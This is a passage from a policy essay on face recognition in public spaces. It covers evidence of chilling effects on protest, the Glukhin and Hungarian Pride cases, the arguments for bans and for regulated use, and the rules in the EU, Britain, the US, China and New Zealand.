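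The closest study of behaviour in the streets comes from China, where Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared places by how much face recognition the local police had bought. Weather that usually goes with unrest led to less unrest where police had bought more. Using the weather helps rule out the possibility that quiet places simply bought more equipment. However, police with better software can also arrest organisers beforehand, and a protest that fails for that reason hasn't been chilled in the sense of the three steps. Long-term trends are even weaker evidence. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) describe protest movements gaining momentum around the world while governments expand their surveillance, but nobody can say how large the protests would have been without that surveillance.

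### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

Fear of consequences is easier to document. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests, as the figure's banner said. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The posts did not include his name, but officers identified him and found his address in less than two days. They also collected recordings from metro stations he had passed through.

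On 30 August officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later they arrested him at a metro station. By his account, they told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying the authorities unless the protest involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure counted as such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283).

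Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record it. The judges in Strasbourg accepted that they had, since nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly he was identified and the Russian government, when asked, didn't deny it. The judges also drew on a report by OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, which said that police almost never acknowledged using the software in their files, even though officers were arresting protesters at work, in cafés and on station platforms days or months after protests.

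The seven judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to private life. He had not blocked anyone or damaged anything. Records of someone's part in a protest reveal political opinions, so the law protects them more strictly. The judges required the "highest level of justification" for live recognition, and punishing a failure to give notice of a protest fell far short of that standard. They also had "strong doubts" about the Russian rules, which allowed face recognition in any judicial proceedings, however minor the offence.

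Cocito (2024) reads the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* as treating face recognition as highly intrusive but allowing it under detailed rules and safeguards. Russia had left the European Convention in September 2022, so the judgment is of more practical use to protesters in countries still bound by the Convention. The officers in the case apparently started from a picture posted online. This matters to those protesters because a British force that deletes live scans could still photograph a march and search for the faces afterwards.

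The judges in Glukhin's case said only that identifying and arresting peaceful protesters in this way "could have" a chilling effect. They cited no attendance figures and didn't need any, because Glukhin had been arrested and fined. Someone who stayed at home out of fear would have a weaker case, especially in the United States. Valeska (2021), in *First Amendment Limitations On Public Disclosure Of Protest Surveillance*, explains that in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to let people challenge an Army surveillance programme based only on a "subjective 'chill'". The rule keeps out speculative claims, but it also shuts out the people who were deterred most, because they never did anything the authorities could punish.

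### Hungary's ban on Pride

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to let police ban gatherings that portrayed homosexuality or transgender identity, and fine people who attended anyway. The change also let police use automated face recognition for any petty offence. Six rights groups said the obvious aim was to frighten people away from Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

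Police banned the Budapest march, but an estimated quarter of a million people came and the police did not intervene (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*). If the law was meant to empty the streets, it failed, but the turnout doesn't show that it deterred nobody. The ban drew in people who came to oppose the government, and they could easily have outnumbered those who stayed at home, such as a teacher afraid for her job.

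Crowds also offer some protection, which face recognition weakens. Suppose police fine every marcher they identify, and officers can identify 500 by hand. Each person's chance of a fine is one in 50 in a crowd of 25,000 and one in 500 in a crowd of 250,000. If software can identify 40 per cent of marchers, the chance is 40 per cent in either crowd. The larger crowd would still offer some protection, because police would have to issue 100,000 fines and defend them in court.

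Prosecutors charged a mayor and an activist over the 2025 Pride events in Budapest and Pécs, and dropped the charges only in June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges*, 2026). By then Viktor Orbán had lost power, and the European Union's highest court had ruled in April against the child protection provision behind the ban. The 2026 Pride went ahead without restrictions. Parliament removed the provision on 13 October 2026, though Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that rights advocates want a review of other discriminatory laws. The rule allowing face recognition for any petty offence is in a separate law, which was still in force in June, when the six groups asked parliament to repeal the rule. Reports of the October vote don't mention it.

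### Feeling safer, and weighing the risk

Defenders of the cameras can reply that scanning also encourages some people to go out. In the London panel's survey, about half of respondents said that police use of the software would make them feel safer. Like the 38 per cent, this figure reflects feelings rather than conduct, and it deserves the same weight. Both groups may be right about how they would react. If 50 people avoid a street festival because of the cameras and 80 others come because of them, attendance rises by 30. That may be a good result for a festival, but at a protest against the police, new attendees would not make up for losing the people who have most reason to fear the police.

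Police also point out that their rules require senior officers to weigh the risk of deterring people, as the High Court noted of the Met's policy. The rule is sensible, but officers have almost no evidence to apply it with. No British figures show how many people a facial recognition van deters, and those who stay away can't be asked at the scene. Forces could start by asking the organisers of nearby events about this beforehand and publishing the answers with each deployment.

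Nottinghamshire Police called face recognition "just another tool to fight crime". Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*, rejects that description because the cameras scan everyone who passes. Even if officers see the cameras as ordinary, they may alarm people who have had bad experiences with the police.

### Whether a secret camera chills anyone

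Face recognition cameras are meant to deter people. A thief who avoids a scanned high street and a student who avoids a scanned rally have both weighed what they want to do against the chance and consequences of being recognised. When police credit the cameras with preventing crime, as the Met did in Croydon, they are relying on people to change their plans out of fear of the cameras, and that fear also affects people who aren't offenders.

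A thief on the watchlist is right to fear the cameras, because officers will arrest him, but a student going to a rally is right to fear them only if the police would do something to her. If the police could convince her that they list only people wanted for serious crimes and discard every other face, she could go to the rally while the thief stayed away. How well the cameras deter him without deterring her therefore depends on whether she believes the rules, and on what the law counts as an offence. In Hungary, attending the march was the offence, and in Moscow it was carrying a cardboard figure with a prop, so the police couldn't have deterred offenders without deterring protesters.

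Keeping face recognition secret seems to prevent changes in behaviour, because people who don't notice the cameras don't change their plans, and the police can still make arrests. Penney's result supports this, because American agencies had been monitoring the internet for years before visits to Wikipedia fell. Big Brother Watch quotes a French colonel who says the technology's power lies in making control "invisible". It also quotes the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, who in January 2026 invoked the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking. Bentham's prison relies on inmates always remembering that they might be watched, whereas the colonel's system works best if people forget about it. Mahmood wanted technology to ensure that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was speaking about the criminal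 justice system, though the campaigners read her remarks as a plan for the whole country.

A face recognition system that nobody knew about would have no chilling effects, but it would give people no chance to avoid the scan, which is a good reason not to judge cameras by chilling effects alone. Police using it would also give up deterrence and have to keep it secret through every arrest and trial.

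Secret scanning tends to become partly known, which may be worse than either full notice or full ignorance. Suppose police scan four of a city's 100 squares on any given day. If accurate signs mark those four, a nervous person can avoid them. If there are no signs and she knows only that police scan four squares somewhere, each square carries a 4 per cent risk of being scanned. Someone who would accept a 10 per cent risk would then go to any square, while someone who would accept no more than 1 per cent, perhaps because her immigration papers are in dispute, would avoid all 100.

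## Proposed rules: bans, permits and codes of practice

Lawmakers have written very different rules for face recognition in public spaces. San Francisco forbids its police to use it. The European Union requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each live police operation, and the British government plans a statute backed by codes of practice. People who enter a scanned area have to guess what the rules allow and whether the police follow them. Any law that allows face recognition has to settle what replaces the consent that passers-by can't give, how to stop others from reusing their images, and whom the operator must tell.

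### The case for a ban

People who want a ban generally claim that widespread scanning would do serious harm, that weaker rules won't contain that harm, and that passers-by can't protect themselves by refusing to be scanned. Their argument depends on all three claims. If passers-by could refuse, for instance, the law could leave the choice to them.

Big Brother Watch bases its claim of harm on an old principle of British policing, that people don't have to identify themselves to officers who don't suspect them of anything. Live scanning reverses this by checking everybody. One van hardly does grave harm, so the claim is about a national network that could find any named person, used by a government to find its opponents. Moscow's police found Nikolay Glukhin within days of his protest with a cardboard figure. Someone who thinks such a government is unlikely in Britain will give the claim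 less weight, though the cameras may still be there after several changes of government.

The fact that people can't give consent doesn't justify a ban by itself. Nobody consents to speed cameras, and in the Bunnings case the impracticality of asking customers counted in the shop's favour. But without consent, people lose a safeguard. Someone who distrusts a shop can refuse its loyalty card, but the cleaner on the footbridge can't refuse to be scanned by the van, so she depends entirely on how well the rules work.

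Some evidence suggests that the present rules work badly. The ICO audited a sample of police forces and found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Big Brother Watch says forces often start a trial without proper oversight and then keep the system, citing Croydon as an example.

One argument against relying on bans is that a government that can't be trusted with limits could also repeal a ban. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave the next year. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but let police use it to investigate violent crimes from 2022.

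A good argument for a ban is that anyone who saw a scanning van would know the police were breaking the law. To spot a breach of a limit on use, an outsider would have to know who was on the watchlist and why. According to Liberty's February 2026 response to the consultation, every live deployment by the Met in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, but nobody outside the force can check how far the names differed from one place to the next.

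Bans work for face recognition vans but much less well for face searches run at a desk. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches for them. San Francisco's ordinance already forbade city departments to use other people's results, so the problem was that nobody was checking, rather than how the rule was drafted.

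### The case for regulated use

Supporters of regulation argue that the technology has real benefits, that courts and regulators can enforce limits, and that a ban leads to hidden use. Gikay proposes that an Act of Parliament set the general rules, oversight and main safeguards, and that secondary legislation add detailed rules for particular uses.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at that year's Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day, but supporters can still count those checks as a success because the law requires these offenders to accept supervision. The figures don't include the number of carnival-goers whose faces the cameras scanned to find the offenders.

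Supporters of a ban can accept all of this and still argue that the most serious cases justify narrow exceptions, not routine scanning, and that the arrests that make the best publicity are only a fraction of the total.

Regulation successfully enforced limits in the Bridges case and in the deletion of unconvicted people's DNA profiles, though both took years.

The claim that bans hide the technology is based on the San Francisco and Austin searches and on the New Orleans officers who used a charity's cameras. The Post found at least five requests for such searches in San Francisco and 13 in Austin over several years, while a single police van in Peterborough scanned about 28,000 faces in six hours. Even if the true number of hidden searches were a hundred times higher, a ban would have spared far more people a scan than it exposed to a secret search. The hidden searches could still do more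 damage per person, because a suspect who doesn't know about a search can't challenge it.

Many of the British proposals fall between a ban and permission with safeguards. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* would prohibit face recognition except in very specific circumstances. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, suggest making specified uses a criminal offence unless the user meets legal conditions. An officer would then have to show that those conditions were met, whereas at present Shaun Thompson has to persuade judges that the Met's policy is unlawful.

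### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known default ban. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
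- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding or identifying someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Before police can use an exception, the member state must pass its own law allowing it, and some may choose not to. The steps after that are roughly these:

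1. The police assess how the system would affect people's basic rights and register it in an EU database.
2. They apply to a judge, or to an independent authority whose decision binds them, and give their reasons.
3. The judge or authority approves the operation only if it is necessary and proportionate, with limits on its time, its place and the people sought.
4. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the data and the results.
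5. They notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products. The European Commission publishes yearly totals.

The Act would greatly restrict an operation like the one in Peterborough. Both people arrested there in May 2026 had failed to appear in court over thefts, and ordinary theft isn't on the Act's list of crimes. The Act also lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for, so the watchlist of 579 would shrink to the few suspected of listed crimes. If a judge approved the operation for those few, the cameras would still compute a template from every face in the square, so the Act protects passers-by mainly by making operations rarer.

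Critics of the exceptions also worry that they will lead to wider use of face recognition. Police can search a city for an abducted child within the hour only if the cameras and software are already in place. If a city buys them for abductions, they will be idle most days, and people will ask why police can't also use them to find burglars.

The prohibition covers live use, including short delays designed to get round it, but not searches of the previous day's recordings. Hungarian police, for example, would have broken the Act if they had scanned a Pride march live in order to fine the marchers, because no petty offence is on the list. Photographing the march and running the pictures through a database a week later falls under separate rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a threat, and require approval within 48 hours for many targeted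 ones. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, data protection law applies, but the Act's own limits don't yet apply to the kind of police search that most resembles what happened to Glukhin.

The amendment left in force other bans that affect reuse and characterisation. Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. This closely describes Clearview's business, but a regulator that couldn't collect a privacy fine from the company will have the same trouble collecting one under the AI Act. The ban doesn't cover pictures gathered to train software that identifies nobody. The Act also bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, with some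 exceptions for police. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. An operator who uses emotion recognition in the street has to tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting crime.

The Act does little to make police tell passers-by about live face scanning. It relies on judges and regulators knowing about each operation, and leaves the rules on signs to data protection law.

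### The British plan

Police in England and Wales still rely on general laws and their own policies when they use face recognition, as the policing minister, Sarah Jones, confirmed in a January 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has also issued guidance that forces must follow.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a statute that would add specific rules for police and other public bodies. In extreme cases, the planned watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using face recognition. Ministers would consult the watchdog in writing a legal code of practice for the police, and would write a separate code for businesses that use the technology against crime. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government will put all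 this in its Police Reform Bill, which would also cover some safeguarding work. The Home Office did not treat the consultation's 1,261 completed online responses and 588 email responses as representative of public opinion.

The main limit on live scanning would allow police to use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". This would fill a gap, since the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police in 2020 for having no rule of this kind. But it would rule out very few deployments in a city. The Met's deployments have identified about nine listed people each on average. If that number varied only by chance, about one deployment in 8,000 would find nobody. Some places are quieter than others, so the true rate of finding nobody must be higher, but an officer planning a session on a London high street could nearly always say honestly that wanted people might pass.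 The limit would have much effect only if the statute also restricted who counts as wanted.

Jones told reporters that she wouldn't expect police to use the technology over an outstanding parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Most of the disputed cases are more serious than that but less serious than murder. Liberty wants Parliament to copy the EU's list of offences, which would exclude ordinary theft. The public may disagree. In research for the ICO, 83 per cent of people were comfortable with police using face recognition to find a terrorism suspect, and 78 per cent were comfortable with its use for suspected theft or burglary. Comfort fell to 65 per cent for finding people whom police suspected were about to commit a crime. Like the Home Office's survey, this one covered face recognition in general, but the results suggest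 that people care more about evidence of an actual crime than about how serious it is.

The ICO doesn't think that adding up many minor harms across the population should justify an intrusive use that seriously harms a few people. In the Bridges case, the judges refused to add up small intrusions on passers-by. If the ICO's principle also applied, the police couldn't add up small thefts to justify using face recognition.

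#### When the watchdog could act

In the EU, judges rule on an operation before it starts, while the British watchdog would mostly act afterwards. An injunction would be useless against a single six-hour deployment, which would be over before the hearing. It would work much better against a continuing practice, such as a permanent camera or an unlawful watchlist policy.

Liberty asked for independent approval of every live deployment. This looks manageable, since the equality commission's statistician analysed 130 Met deployments from a period of about nine months, or roughly one every two days. Liberty accepts that approving each retrospective search isn't feasible. Police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 4,200 hours, the work of some 30 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but reviewers who spent only ten minutes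 on each request might approve nearly all of them.

The Home Office's announcement does not require outside approval in advance, but it includes £11 million to triple the number of vans. This supports a complaint by Liberty and Big Brother Watch that the government had decided to expand live scanning before it asked the public about the rules.

#### What a code can do

Much depends on the codes of practice, which can differ widely. The ICO warned in February that such codes aren't usually directly enforceable. A regulator normally has to show that an organisation broke the underlying law, and can use the code only as a guide to what that law requires. The ICO therefore wanted the statute to include as much detail as possible and Parliament to approve any code.

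Scotland has a statutory code for police use of biometrics, which its parliament approved in November 2022. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* described the Scottish rules on police images as comprehensive, at a time when Scottish police hadn't used live recognition. But O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, reports that the same commissioner, Brian Plastow, was asking for new legislation on live recognition in September 2026, apparently because he didn't think the general code he oversees was enough.

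William Webster, who oversees biometrics in England and Wales, supports the November plan but listed what it leaves open in Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November. He asked:

- which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code;
- how officials will measure necessity and proportionality;
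- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable;
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice;
- how national technical standards will emerge;
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses;
- whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

The first question matters most, because purposes listed only in the code could widen one version at a time, as Immigration Enforcement's did.

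#### What the critics asked for

The ICO, Big Brother Watch and Liberty had all responded to the consultation in February. The ICO disagreed with giving every oversight function to a single body, because it already enforces data protection law against the police, assumed it would keep that role, and feared contradictory rulings. The Home Office now intends the new body to consolidate and expand the work of existing overseers. This could conflict with the ICO's position, but the conflict may be avoidable because the ICO did not object to merging two smaller offices. The ICO also warned that if the new rules weakened existing protections, the EU might stop treating British data protection as adequate, which would disrupt the exchange of police data. European law therefore has some influence over a British statute, even though the AI Act doesn't apply to British police.

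Big Brother Watch wanted an explicit ban on live recognition, with the AI Act as the minimum, and rules for private users. It was promised rules for private users, but in a separate code. Liberty welcomed the government's commitment to a dedicated law in the 2026 King's Speech, but its February requests were much stricter than the November plan. It wanted to ban face recognition at protests, scraped databases, police use of search engines such as PimEyes, and searches of passport, immigration or driving licence photographs. It reported that Met computers had accessed PimEyes 2,337 times in three months. *Civil society* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes a joint letter that digital rights groups sent the Home Office in June 2026 on the minimum protections they thought necessary.

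Liberty asked police to announce deployments 14 days ahead, except in emergencies, both at the site and on a central register. At present a force may only post on social media that morning. One such post about Croydon had 350 views when Liberty checked it two days later. Two weeks' notice might also warn some wanted people, but anyone who avoids Croydon for a day will still be wanted at the next deployment there. The Home Office didn't mention advance notice when it announced the plan.

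### American bans and consent laws

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of face recognition, and Oakland, Boston and others followed. These bans apply only to city departments. Shops and federal agents can still scan faces, so ICE officers can use their face recognition phone app in a city that bans its own police from using the technology. Several British councils, including Islington and South Oxfordshire, have passed motions calling for bans, but these are symbolic because councils don't control the police.

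Portland, Oregon, is one of the few places that ban face recognition by both police and private businesses. Since January 2021, the city has prohibited businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, with exceptions that include unlocking one's own phone. A person scanned illegally can sue for damages.

Illinois made consent compulsory in 2008. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their face templates and how long it will keep them, and get a written release. It may not sell the templates, and must destroy them when it no longer needs them or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A shop can't get a written release from everyone who passes its camera,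 so the law in effect bans it from using face recognition on strangers. State and local government, including the police, are exempt.

The right to sue made this law far more effective than most, and companies complained that it was ruinous. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan counted as a separate breach. An employee who clocked in and out with a fingerprint for five years could claim for about 2,400 scans, or $2.4 million at the lower rate. Legislators changed this in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, which would reduce that employee's claim to $1,000.

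Other states have since added rules but mostly left enforcement to officials. Colorado has required written policies and consent for biometric data since July 2025. Texas obtained $1.375 billion from Google in May 2025 to settle privacy claims that included face and voice data. Under another Texas law, in effect since 1 January 2026, a picture being online doesn't count as consent from the person in it unless that person made it public. This counters Clearview's argument about public photographs more directly than most privacy laws do, though it gives less protection to people who post their own selfies. The same law bars Texas government bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data or online images without consent, but only if doing so would infringe their constitutional or other legal rights. American courts have rarely found such rights in a public street, so this condition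 may greatly narrow the ban.

### China and New Zealand

China uses face recognition widely and also regulates it. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had sued after it replaced fingerprint entry with face scans. Measures issued by the internet regulator and the police ministry took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for using face recognition, and may not make it the only way to verify someone if another method would do. If they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately from any other agreement. Face data should normally stay on the device that collected it, and organisations that store the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

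Cameras in public places face a different test, which is that they must be necessary for public security, and the operator must put up conspicuous signs. Under China's main privacy law, an operator may not use the images for anything else without separate consent. On paper, this strictly limits reuse, and it would stop a shopping centre from using its security cameras to recognise rich customers. It does little to restrain the state, which counts preventing protests as public security, and protesters have no independent court in which to contest this. The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so they wouldn't have protected the students in Duke's footage.

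New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. It applies to companies and public bodies. The code doesn't require consent, but an organisation has to show that its system is effective for a lawful purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the benefit outweighs the risk to privacy. If the benefit goes mainly to the organisation, it must outweigh the risk substantially. An organisation that doesn't yet know whether its system works can test it in a limited trial.

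People must get a clear notice of the purpose and any alternative to being scanned, before or when the system collects their data. The code also restricts using biometrics to infer people's health, mood or membership of a protected group. Unlike the codes that worried the ICO, this one has legal force. Breaching it counts as breaching the Privacy Act, and a tribunal can award damages.

A supermarket trial in 2024 helped shape opinion on the code. Foodstuffs North Island scanned faces in 25 stores to spot people it had barred for violence or other harmful behaviour. The privacy commissioner's inquiry counted about 226 million scans and 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The company's evaluators compared the stores with similar ones that had no cameras, which the Met did not do in Croydon, and estimated a 16 per cent fall in serious harmful behaviour. The commissioner found that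 the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The system produced about one alert for every 130,000 scans, and whether that is proportionate still depends on how seriously one takes a scan that the system deletes.

### Why shops and police follow different rules

Police in a van on a British high street and a supermarket with a camera over its door can both compute a template from a passing man's face and compare it with a list. The police need a senior officer's approval and must show that the processing is strictly necessary. The supermarket follows a different part of data protection law, and a manager can add him to its list because she believes he stole something last week.

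Lawyers give a historical explanation for why the law treats public authorities and companies differently. Human rights law developed to protect people from governments, so the Human Rights Act binds public authorities and not ordinary companies. Unlike a shop, the state can also imprison people. Customers can go to another shop, but that is little help to someone in a small town if every supermarket there has put them on a shared list.

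Page (2026), in *Two cameras, two rules*, argues that the planned law should cover private users, particularly of live recognition, because private and police scans take place in the same public places. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) would define the scope by what a tool is for, and include councils and the tax and benefits authorities when they enforce the law. Liberty gives the example of Hammersmith and Fulham Council, which plans to spend £3.2 million on surveillance technology including live recognition, and concedes in its own document that the scheme "cannot and does not operate without a police support team". If the law applied only to police cameras, the council could scan faces outside its rules and the police could then make the arrests.

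Retailers' and police use of face recognition is also becoming harder to separate. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) describes software from Facewatch, which supplies face recognition to retailers, that can send people's photographs to the police without those people knowing. The police then receive the result of a live scan that no officer had to authorise. Liberty doesn't ask for the new law to cover private companies in general, but wants any information that reaches the police from a private scan to meet the same standard as the police's own. This would close the gap without applying rules designed for people with the power to arrest to small shops. The ICO thinks extending police-style oversight to private users needs further consultation, and doubts the value of merely asking them to "have regard to" the police rules.

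Other jurisdictions divide the rules for police and businesses differently. The EU AI Act's ban on live identification applies to police, while the GDPR governs shops and rarely lets them scan strangers. Illinois requires companies to get written consent but exempts the police, so Chicago residents have strong protection in shops and hardly any from police in the street.

| Model | What replaces consent | What stops reuse | Whom the operator must tell |
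|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, live police use | A listed purpose and approval by a judge or independent authority | Searches only for specific people; ban on untargeted scraping | The approving authority and two regulators; signs depend on data protection law |
| British plan of November 2026 | Officers' belief that wanted people could be present, plus proportionality | Not yet settled | The new watchdog; notice to the public not yet settled |
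| San Francisco | Nothing, as city police may not scan | Ban on using other agencies' results, weakly enforced | Nobody, as there should be no scans |
| Portland | Nothing, as neither the city nor most businesses may scan | The ban itself | Nobody, as there should be no scans |
| Illinois | Nothing: companies need written consent, and government is exempt | No sale; deletion within three years | The person scanned, in writing |
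| China | Public security for cameras in public places; separate consent for most other uses | Storage on the device; public images for security only; training exempt | Passers-by, through signs; the authorities above 100,000 faces |
| New Zealand | Proof that the system is effective, necessary and proportionate | Limits on inferring health, mood or protected traits | The people scanned, before or during collection |
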